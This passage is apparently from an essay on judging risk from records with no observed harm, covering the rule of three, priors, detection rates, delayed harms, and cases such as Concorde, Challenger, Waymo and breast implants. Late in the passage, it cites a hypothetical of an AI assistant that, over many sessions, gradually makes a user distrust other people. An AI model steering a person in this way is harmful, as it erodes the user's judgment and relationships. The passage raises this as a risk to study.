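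Statisticians call such a prior uninformative because it is meant to add no information to the data. There are several uninformative priors, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that they can give very different results when the harm has never occurred. The paper uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make organs show up on scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. Doctors have given a new agent to 167 patients and seen no reaction.

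| Belief before the 167 patients | 95% upper bound on the new agent's risk |
| --- | --- |
| Every risk from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 1.8% |
| Risks near 0 and near 100% are likelier than those between (the Jeffreys prior) | 1.1% |
| Nearly all the probability is at the two extremes | Almost zero |
| The average risk matches the old agent's, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75% | 0.11% |

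Statisticians have used versions of the first three priors as neutral starting points. Under each, the risk is as likely to be above 50% as below it, which no radiologist would believe about a contrast agent. With only ten patients, the bounds differ more, ranging from almost zero to 24%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on what people know, such as the one in the last row.

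That advice is right, but it needs care. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had a reaction, so the record is weak evidence. Yet with the informed prior, the average estimate of the risk falls almost sevenfold, from 0.15% to 0.022%. This is because Winkler and colleagues fitted a curve to the two stated beliefs that puts most of the probability on risks very close to zero, and the clean record then removes much of the probability left on higher risks. A reviewer of such a calculation should ask what the whole prior implies and whether anyone believes it.

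Winkler and colleagues also found that using a "conservative" upper bound on an error rate can understate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that Casey was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, and nobody had yet seen a false positive. By the rule of three, the rate was at most 3 in 13,000. Using that figure made the chance that Casey was ill just under 2%, whereas a rate of zero made it 100%. The best available estimate, which used a prior based on expert advice, gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a chance of illness of about 5%.

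They recommend keeping the full range of possible rates and calculating from it whatever figure the decision needs. The average rate is the right figure for weighing the expected harm of lifting a limit against the benefit. If all rates seemed equally likely at the start, the average after n trials without harm is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the upper bound. Meeting the threshold of 0.1% a year would then take about 1,000 years without harm rather than 3,000, so a ten-year record would be far too short either way.

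### Concorde

The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde caught fire as it left Paris and crashed into a hotel. All 109 people on board and four on the ground died. That one crash took Concorde from statistically the safest plane in the skies to one of the least safe, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower*.

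Concorde's earlier reputation for safety was based on years without a fatal crash, but *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (AirSafe Journal, 2000) counted flights. The Concorde fleet, never more than 14 aircraft, had made fewer than 80,000 flights in its history, while the world's Boeing 737s made more than that every ten days. Even a month without a 737 crash would have been weak evidence that the aircraft was safe. One fatal crash in 80,000 flights is a rate of 12.5 per million flights, the highest on the journal's list.

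If we take the count as 80,000 flights, the rule of three gives an upper bound before the crash of about 37 fatal accidents per million flights. Large passenger jets at the time had roughly one serious accident per million flights, so the clean record was compatible with a plane dozens of times more dangerous than an ordinary airliner. The odds calculation also shows that the record was weak evidence of safety. A plane that crashed once per million flights had a 92% chance of completing 80,000 flights without a crash, compared with 37% for a plane that crashed 12.5 times per million. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely in 1976 should still have given the higher rate a probability of about 28% just before the crash.

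Concorde's reputation after the crash was no better founded than its earlier one. With one crash in 80,000 flights, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 0.3 to 70 crashes per million flights, so Concorde might have been safer than most airliners or far worse than any. The AirSafe Journal itself raised the question of whether the new rate was a fair measure.

Concorde's near misses, events in which part of the path to a disaster occurred but the disaster did not, were better evidence than its count of clean flights. Investigators of the fatal crash concluded that debris from a burst tyre had punctured one or more fuel tanks and started the fire. *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* (Tyrepress) reports that French investigators counted 57 tyre bursts since 1976, and that bursts had damaged fuel tanks at least six times before the crash. That is about one damaged tank for every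 13,000 flights. Six cases without a crash are too few to show that a seventh would be harmless, because even if each had a 39% chance of causing a crash, there would be a 5% chance that none of them did. But they did show engineers which part of the plane to strengthen, which the count of clean flights could not.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare per mile, so a driverless car needs a very long record without a death before anyone can compare it with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. That figure is 3 divided by the death rate for human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at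 25 miles an hour would take over twelve years to cover the distance. Showing that driverless cars are modestly better would take billions of miles.

Companies have since collected miles much faster than a test fleet could, by selling rides. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, has published crash data covering the 127 million miles its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of September 2025. If no one had died over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate.

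At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars, and in both crashes another vehicle had run into the Waymo. Whether this is a clean record depends on how the harm is defined. Counting only deaths that the driverless car caused would leave the record clean, but the human rate of 1.09 includes people killed by someone else's mistake, so the two figures would not be comparable. Counting both deaths gives an observed rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles, with a 95% range from about 0.2 to 5.7, so the cars could be several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous. A reviewer should define the harm before looking at the record, because someone who has already seen it can too easily choose the definition that keeps it clean.

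Less severe crashes are much more informative because there are many more of them. Waymo estimated that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Since serious and fatal crashes have many of the same causes, this is good evidence that the cars also kill fewer people, and it was available long before there was enough data to compare deaths alone. The method works only for harms that have a milder, more common form with the same causes, which some disasters do not have.

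### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained why testing cannot demonstrate such a rate for software. By the rule of three, the test needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running at once 342 years. By the end of 2002, all the world's large Western-built passenger jets had flown a total of only about 680 million hours.

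Butler and Finelli also examined having separate teams write several versions of a program as a possible way round the problem. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the versions failed independently, two would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and proving independence at such low rates would take as much testing as proving the original claim.

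Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how long a system with a clean record will go on working. Suppose it has run for t hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is then

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for some time without failure has about even odds of running for equally long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. These figures are rough because the prior matters here too. The equivalent of the Jeffreys prior gives a 71% chance for the next 1,000 hours. But no reasonable prior expressing ignorance would justify confidence in a billion hours without failure after a record of only 1,000.

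Confidence in a very reliable system must therefore come mostly from something other than its operating record. Engineers can examine the design, prove mathematically that the software meets its specification, or add a simple mechanical backup that does not depend on the software. Airliners fly safely with software that nobody has tested for 3 billion hours, so these methods evidently work well in aviation, where engineers have decades of experience with similar systems. They are less reassuring for a new kind of technology whose workings people do not yet understand.

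### When the calculation is enough

All these figures depend on assumptions that a reviewer has to check. The rule of three requires independent trials, each a fresh chance for the harm to occur. A fleet of cars running the same software on the same sunny streets provides fewer independent trials than its mileage suggests. A commenter on Cook's article made the same point about typos, noting that if they cluster on a few pages, a run of clean pages is effectively a smaller sample than it seems.

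The rate must also stay constant. The same reader noted that if an author edited the early chapters more carefully than the later ones, clean early pages would be weak evidence about the end of the book. Restricted use of a technology is often like the early chapters, because trained people work carefully with a limited version. A later, more powerful version may have a different rate of harm.

The record must also be complete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. If people missed some of the harm, or some has not had time to appear, the true rate may be well above the calculated bound.

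If the upper bound is above the threshold, the record alone cannot justify lifting the limit, even if the assumptions hold. Whoever wants the limit lifted needs other evidence, such as a test of the mechanism by which the harm would occur. If the bound is below the threshold and the assumptions clearly hold, the calculation is enough to justify lifting the limit.

The contrast agent could meet that test. To show with 95% confidence that the new agent is no riskier than the old one, doctors would need 2,000 patients (3 / 0.0015) without a serious reaction. Serious reactions to contrast agents usually begin within an hour, while hospital staff are present, and one patient's reaction does not affect another's. If the agent stays the same and later patients resemble the first 2,000, a hospital that accepted the old agent's risk would have no reason to keep a special limit on the new one.

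## Checking whether the harm would have been seen

People watch for few feared harms as closely as hospital staff watch for reactions to a contrast agent. A technology may have no recorded harm because people missed the damage, because something other than the technology's safety prevented it, or because the harm takes years to appear.

### Adding detection to the calculation

A technology's record stays clean until the harm occurs and someone notices it and traces it to the technology. Let q be the chance that a dangerous technology would have caused the harm during the period under review. (q had a different meaning in the calculation of the standard of proof.) Let d be the detection probability, the chance that someone would have noticed the harm and identified its cause.

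1. The chance that a dangerous technology causes harm that someone detects is q × d.
2. The chance that nobody detects any harm is therefore 1 − qd. This covers both the case where no harm occurred and the case where people missed it.
3. A safe technology causes no harm, so, leaving false alarms aside, its chance of a clean record is 1.
4. The formula for updating the odds then becomes:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger beforehand × (1 − qd)

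Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% probability that the technology is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. If q and d are both 0.95, a clean record multiplies the odds by 0.0975, and the probability of danger falls to about 1%. If q is 0.5 and d is 0.2, a record that looks identical multiplies the odds by 0.9, and the probability falls only to about 9%.

The table gives the probability of danger after a clean record for these values and the combinations between them, always starting from 10%.

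| | d = 0.95 | d = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| q = 0.95 | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| q = 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.1% |

Further years without observed harm lower the odds of danger only if each year brings a new chance of detecting it. Often the same blind spot persists from year to year. Suppose there is an even chance that the monitoring does not work at all and an even chance that it catches 95% of harms. The odds of danger can then fall by at most half, however many years pass without observed harm, because broken monitoring would detect nothing even if the technology were dangerous. A 10% probability of danger, for example, would never fall below 5.3%. Testing the monitoring would be more useful than waiting another decade.

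### Nobody was looking, or nobody reported it

Drug regulators depend heavily on doctors and patients choosing to report suspected side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported there.

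Doctors fail to report most serious reactions too. In general practice they did somewhat better with these than with reactions overall, missing a median of 80%, but in hospitals the figure was still 95%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, so doctors can hardly overlook it. Yet only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. A legal duty to report does not solve the problem. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* cites international studies in which fewer than 5% of reactions were reported, including in places where reporting is mandatory.

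Under-reporting weakens the rule of three. If people report a fraction d of injuries, a run of n patients with no reported injury provides as much evidence as n × d closely watched patients, and the upper bound on the injury rate rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). Ten thousand patients without a reported reaction would give a bound of 0.03% if every reaction were reported. At a reporting rate of 6%, they count as 600 patients and the bound is 0.5%.

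The chance of noticing that a drug is harmful can be much higher than the chance that any one injury is reported, because a few reports may be enough to start an inquiry. If a drug injures 100 patients and each injury has a 6% chance of being reported, there is a 99.8% chance of at least one report. If it injures only 10, the chance is 46%.

A single report of an illness helps only if it makes somebody suspect the drug. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it only after millions of people had taken it. Many of its users were older people with arthritis, among whom heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame a painkiller. Thousands of extra cases of a common illness can go unnoticed for this reason, though a few cases of a very rare illness may stand out. Researchers can find the extra cases,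 but somebody has to set up a study that compares users with similar people who did not take the drug.

To estimate d, a reviewer can follow an injury through each step that must succeed before the regulator learns of it. *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that a reaction may never reach the national system even when someone recognises it at the bedside. Suppose the patient must see a doctor, the doctor must suspect the drug and file a report, and someone at the agency must connect that report with others. If each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time, the regulator learns of only 24% of injuries. Measuring d is better still, either by searching a small sample intensively, as the drug researchers did, or by planting test cases, as inspectors do when they carry dummy weapons through airport security.

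### Harm that people knew about but did not disclose

Sometimes people detect the harm but don't publish what they found. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review of 28 studies that compared published articles on drug trials with unpublished documents on the same trials. A median of 46% of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Journals' length limits may explain some of the gap, and an adverse event can be as minor as a headache. Still, a reviewer who read only the journals would often find no mention of side effects in trials whose researchers had recorded them.

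Bad news is most likely to go undisclosed when the people who collect the data would lose money from it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how companies in earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted doubt about the science, then cited the lack of proof as a reason to wait. The paper also criticizes selective disclosure by AI developers. It recommends that regulators start with rules that produce evidence, because demanding strong evidence before requiring any disclosure can make that evidence harder to get.

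None of this is evidence that a particular company is hiding something. A company with nothing to hide has the same clean record as one that conceals well, so the reviewer should give the record little weight until outsiders can check it. Before relying on it, the reviewer can ask for access to raw incident logs, protection for employees who speak up and penalties for concealment, all of which raise d.

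### When the restriction keeps the record clean

When a restriction prevents the harm it targets, the absence of harm will look like evidence that the restriction is unnecessary. The U.S. Supreme Court divided over this problem in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), a case about the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 5 of the Act required certain states and counties, most of them in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Five justices struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, which ended the requirement in practice.

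Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the majority thought the law's "very success" demanded its dormancy. Reed College's *Ginsburg, Dissenting* quotes her as saying that dropping the approval rule while it was still working was like "throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet".

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that burdens on the states must be justified by current needs, and that conditions had changed greatly. In Alabama, the gap between white and Black voter registration had shrunk from about 50 percentage points in 1965 to about one in 2004. Roberts accepted that the Act deserved much of the credit, but argued that if defenders of the rule could always attribute good behaviour to deterrence, no record could be clean enough to end it.

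Roberts was right that an argument from deterrence alone would make any restriction permanent, but Ginsburg also had evidence that local officials were still proposing discriminatory changes. According to Reed College's account of the dissent, the Justice Department had addressed more than 1,500 discriminatory practices in the covered places over 22 years, more than one a week. If officials had stopped proposing such changes, the approval process would have had little to block, and Roberts's case would have been much stronger.

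What happens after a restriction is lifted is also evidence. The National Constitution Center's *13.4 Primary Source Shelby County v. Holder* notes that within 24 hours of the ruling, Texas announced that its photo ID law would take effect. So the restriction had been blocking the law, though people disagree about how much harm such laws do.

People have had the same argument about Y2K for a quarter of a century. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these programs would fail or give wrong answers in 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many of the engineers believe that the repairs worked. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also avoided serious trouble. That comparison is useful but inconclusive, because those countries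 relied less on old computers and could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

The faults are better evidence. Programmers found many real Y2K date errors during testing, and some they missed caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and wrongly put more than 150 of them in the low-risk group for Down's syndrome. The repairs therefore prevented some harm, but nobody can show how much, or whether it justified the full cost.

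In the formula, an effective restriction lowers q. Suppose that a dangerous technology would have had a 95% chance of causing harm during the period without the restriction, and that the restriction cuts this to 5%. Even if any harm had a 95% chance of being detected, a clean record lowers the probability that the technology is dangerous only from 10% to 9.6%. To learn what the technology would do without the restriction, the reviewer can count what the restriction has stopped, such as rejected applications or leaks caught by a containment system. The reviewer can also compare restricted places with similar places that never had the restriction.

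### Catastrophes that leave no witnesses

If a disaster would kill everyone, anyone looking back at history will find that it has not happened, however likely it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore make such disasters look rarer than they are. The title refers to the part of possible history that no observer could look back on.

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption, 5 have one and survive, and 45 die out. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high. The deadlier the event, the more the historical record understates its chance. For events that would certainly cause extinction,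 they concluded that people should place no confidence in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half of the evidence, because survival itself suggests that the eruption rate is low. To see how the two halves fit together, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven. People look back over eleven periods and find a single eruption, which their ancestors survived.

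- The fact that anyone survived all eleven periods favours the low rate by about 281 to 1, because at the high rate life would almost certainly have ended.
- Given survival, the fact that there was only one eruption favours the high rate by about 4 to 1, because worlds that survive a high rate are mostly the lucky ones with few eruptions.
- Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 72 to 1.

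Someone who counted the eruptions and ignored survival would also get 72 to 1, because the 10% chance of surviving the eruption is the same under both rates and cancels out. Thomas attributes the factor of 5.5 to taking the second step without the first.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. If an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, the Martian could have discovered it, but no one on Earth could have. Still, if the Martian and a person on Earth know the same history, they have the same evidence about volcanoes and should reach the same estimate, even though the person on Earth could not have had different evidence.

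One premise is open to dispute. Some philosophers think that people should first reason as if they did not know who they were, and in that case the number of people who ever live can affect the probability of an eruption. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a bizarre situation. That seems right, since otherwise a gambler would have to consider the world's future population before estimating a coin's bias.

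If Thomas is right, we don't need to discount the evidence from a long history of survival because of an anthropic shadow. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years. If natural disasters had a 7 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year, it would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. New technologies have no comparable history. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the rule of three, 81 years without an event only put an upper bound of almost 4% on the annual probability. Such a short record would be weak evidence of safety with or without an anthropic shadow.

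A more ordinary selection effect does distort reviews. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless as evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. It would be good evidence if the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100. A reviewer who surveys the companies now using a technology also sees only survivors if the companies that had bad accidents have since closed. The reviewer can avoid this by listing everyone who started using the technology and finding out what became of them.

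### Challenger

Like Concorde, the space shuttle had near misses long before its first disaster. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

The engineers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, rings in the type of joint that later failed showed damage on seven of the 24 flights. Inspectors found erosion, escaping gas or signs of heat on 14 flights if the joints at the rocket nozzles are also counted.

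NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded by deciding how much damage was acceptable. They calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. They accepted that margin of about 5% and kept flying. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum. NASA then formally barred launches because of the problem, but waived the bar for six flights in a row.

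In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman objected that officials had treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to feel better about the second. Officials had also noted that the erosion on one flight went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the rings to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack. The erosion meant that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they could not know that the erosion would be no worse on the next flight.

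Feynman found a similar problem in the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. US aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, but NASA counted only a completely broken blade, so it could say that no engine had yet failed.

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe returns were too few to show which estimate was better, since the 95% upper bound on the chance of loss per flight was still about 12%. Damage to the rubber O-rings was much more informative, particularly when compared with launch temperature, because cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to seal a gap.

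| Joint temperature at launch | Earlier flights | Flights with damage to this type of joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20, one with boosters lost at sea | 3 |

On the night before the launch, with the joint expected to be far colder than on any earlier flight, managers and engineers discussed temperature but compared only the flights that had shown damage. These had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. Every undamaged flight had been warm, so a pattern appears when those flights are included as a comparison.

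The damage on the four cold flights might have had another cause. In early 1984 NASA began testing the seals of these joints with higher air pressure, which probably blew holes in the protective putty and let more hot gas reach the rings. All four flights came after this change. But six of the 15 flights tested at the higher pressure had damage to these joints, including the four coldest of the 15. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of that would have been 1 in 91. The line between cold and warm flights was drawn after the results were known, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, but it was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

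Engineers had detected the problem, but much of this information never reached the people who made the decision. An 18-page analysis in early 1985 warned that cold made leaks more likely, but by the top-level review it had been reduced to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who decided to launch did not know about the recent history of the O-rings or the engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts.

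In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be inspected to estimate the probability that these joints would fail catastrophically. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of the joint at launch, and about 2% if the launch had been postponed until it was 60°F. They were working with hindsight, and 31°F was 22 degrees below the lowest temperature in the data, so the exact figure is uncertain. But even a much lower estimate would have been far above the managers' 1 in 100,000.

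### Why near misses make people bolder

NASA's mistake is common. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations struggle to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes and then feel safer.

In one of their experiments, people judged a manager who had skipped a check before the launch of an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded and others that it failed. A third group read that the craft developed a serious fault, but the mission was saved because the craft happened to be lined up with the sun. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. People rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success.

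In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley put people in charge of a simulated Mars rover and asked them whether to drive on through bad weather or stop. All the participants received figures on how often such conditions caused a failure, but one group also read a paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on than the control group.

When a risk is unknown, a safe outcome is some evidence that it is low. But the participants already knew the odds. If each drive has, say, a one-in-six chance of wrecking the rover, the chance on the fourth drive is still one in six after three safe drives. Participants who took the extra paragraph as reassurance were therefore reacting to how the risk felt. The experiments used short, invented scenarios, so they cannot show how large the effect is in a real organisation, but NASA behaved in much the same way for years with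 lives at stake.

How people see a near miss also affects how much risk they take. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and are more willing to take precautions when they see the same event as a disaster that almost happened.

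A reviewer can judge a near miss by asking what stopped the disaster. If a safety system stopped it as designed, the near miss was a successful test of that system, though only one test. If it was luck, such as the wind blowing the other way, nothing protected anyone and the next event may end differently. The erosion of the O-rings was a lucky escape, because nobody had designed the rings to withstand it.

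### Learning from precursors

Studying near misses can also answer a question about risk far sooner than waiting for disasters. Feynman pointed out that unless the chance of losing a shuttle was tiny, a reasonable number of flights would produce problems and near failures, and ordinary statistics could then be used to estimate that chance. The National Academies later similarly used the O-rings as a worked example of trend analysis and risk assessment for NASA.

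The method is to break the path to disaster into steps and measure each one:

chance of disaster = chance of the precursor × chance that the precursor leads to disaster

Suppose a seal leaks on one run in 100, and a backup fails to contain one leak in 100, so that disaster follows one run in 10,000. Showing that the rate is this low from clean runs alone would take about 30,000 runs. But 1,000 runs will produce about ten leaks, which is enough for a rough estimate of how often the seal leaks. To test the backup, engineers can cause 300 leaks on a test stand. If the backup contains them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. Together, these 1,300 or so trials provide most of the evidence that 30,000 clean runs would.

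The method can also show that a limit should be lifted. If the precursors are very rare and the backup holds whenever engineers test it, the reviewer has stronger evidence of safety than an equally short period of use without harm could provide. The method works only if people know the steps that lead to the disaster and record them when they occur. A long list of reported near misses may be a good sign, because it shows that staff are looking for them, while a hazardous plant that reports none probably has a low d.

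The tests must also reproduce the conditions in which the backup will have to work, because whatever causes the first failure may disable the backup too. Each shuttle joint had a second O-ring for use if the first one leaked. But pressure inside the rocket bent the joint and could pull the metal away from the second ring, and cold made both rings slow to spring back. NASA had officially stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup in 1982, but its managers and Thiokol's went on citing it as a reason to fly.

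## Allowing for harms that take years to appear

Even perfect monitoring cannot detect a harm that has not appeared yet. From 1958 to 1985, American doctors gave patients growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of dead people, and some of it carried the agent that causes Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a fatal brain disease. Of the nearly 7,700 people who received the hormone through a national programme, at least 33 developed CJD. According to the FDA's *Recommendations to Reduce the Possible Risk of Transmission of Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* (2022), the first symptoms came 14 to 45 years after treatment began, 28 on average. A reviewer who checked every patient ten years after the first injection would have found no CJD.

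### Counting each exposure by its age

The rule of three treats every exposure as a completed trial. When harm takes years to appear, a recent exposure is only partly complete, so it should count for less. Let F(age) be the share of harms that would have appeared by a given age, measured from the time of exposure.

1. If an exposure eventually causes harm with probability p, the chance that the harm has already appeared is p × F(age).
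2. Add up F(age) over all exposures and call the total E. When p is small, the chance that no harm has appeared anywhere is close to e^(−p × E).
3. Setting that chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/E.

The effective exposure, E, replaces the number of trials in the rule of three. If a harm is detected with probability d, the bound becomes 3/(d × E).

Suppose an implant causes a disease that never appears in the first five years and then appears evenly over the next ten, so that F is 0 at five years, 50% at ten and 100% at fifteen. Surgeons have used the implant for ten years and nobody has fallen ill. The table compares steady use, at 1,000 patients a year, with use that started at 10 patients a year and doubled annually.

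| Average time since surgery | F | Patients, steady use | Effective patients | Patients, doubling use | Effective patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.5 years | 45% | 1,000 | 450 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 8.5 years | 35% | 1,000 | 350 | 20 | 7 |
| 7.5 years | 25% | 1,000 | 250 | 40 | 10 |
| 6.5 years | 15% | 1,000 | 150 | 80 | 12 |
| 5.5 years | 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 160 | 8 |
| Under 5 years | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 9,920 | 0 |
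| Total | | 10,000 | 1,250 | 10,230 | 41.5 |

Ignoring latency gives an upper bound on the risk of 0.03% in both cases. Correcting for it raises the bound to 0.24% under steady use and about 7% under doubling use. Under doubling use, all the evidence comes from the first 310 patients, and the other 9,920 add nothing yet.

### Fast growth keeps the record young

If use doubles every year, the latest year's exposures slightly outnumber all the earlier ones put together. About half of all exposures are therefore less than a year old, three-quarters less than two years old, and 97% less than five. These shares stay the same for as long as the doubling continues, so the average exposure is about as recent after twenty years as after ten.

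Effective exposure grows, but it lags behind use. If use doubles every year and a harm always takes eight years to appear, only about 1 exposure in 256 is old enough to have caused harm. When the first victims fall ill, there are therefore about 255 more recent exposures for every one that old. A regulator who stops all use that day cannot prevent the harm those recent exposures will cause.

When a harm comes from repeated use, the reviewer also has to choose the right unit to count. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be acceptable, but over many sessions the assistant makes it harder for the person to consider other views. They offer this as a possibility to investigate but give no evidence that it is common.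 If it happens, a billion short conversations with new users would reveal little about it, so the reviewer should count people who have used the assistant for years.

### Silicone breast implants

Companies began selling silicone gel breast implants in the United States in 1962. In the early 1980s the FDA became concerned about frequent complications near the implant, and doctors had published reports of cancer and connective tissue disease in some women. The agency asked the makers for evidence of safety. In 1992 it decided that they had not supplied enough and took the implants off the market, except for uses such as reconstruction after cancer surgery. According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the FDA's commissioner David Kessler stressed that the makers had not proved the implants safe, but that nobody had found them dangerous.

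In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the research and found no evidence that the implants caused cancer, autoimmune disease or other illness throughout the body. The main problems were local, such as rupture, infection and painful hardening of the scar tissue around the implant.

The FDA approved implants from two companies, Allergan and Mentor, in November 2006. It relied on studies that had followed hundreds of women, for four years in Allergan's case and three in Mentor's (FDA, 2011). The agency knew it had little data on rare or late harms, so it required each company to run six more studies, one of which had to follow more than 40,000 women for ten years.

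The campaign group Public Citizen had objected that women might keep these implants for 10 to 30 years. In its *Statement Regarding Petitions to Block FDA Approval of Silicone Gel Breast Implants*, the group asked why the companies did not have even five years of reliable data thirteen years after the restriction. The question was fair, because the restriction had produced very little long-term evidence in that time. Waiting reveals long-term harms only if somebody follows the patients.

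In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between breast implants and anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a rare cancer of the immune system. By then 5 to 10 million women worldwide had implants. The agency knew of 359 cases in March 2017, according to Citeline's *Cases Of Rare Lymphoma Linked To Breast Implants Increase*. Figures in the American Society of Plastic Surgeons' *FDA issues BIA-ALCL update, qualifies BREAST-Q* imply a total of 573 cases and 33 deaths by July 2019. That month Allergan recalled its textured Biocell implants at the FDA's request.

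The number of reported cases has continued to rise since the recall. The FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* lists 1,380 cases and 64 deaths by June 2024. Part of the increase probably comes from doctors now knowing what to look for, but latency also contributes, because women who received textured implants before the recall are still developing the disease. In reports that give the interval, the median time from the last implant to diagnosis is eight years. At least 1,010 of the cases involved textured implants, and only one involved a woman known to have had a smooth implant and no known textured one.

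### Whether the 2006 approval was a mistake

The studies behind the approval were too small to reliably detect the lymphoma. Mentor's included 1,007 women, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, and Allergan's included 715. Citeline reports that by 2018, estimates of the lifetime risk for a woman with textured implants ranged from 1 in 3,817 to 1 in 30,000.

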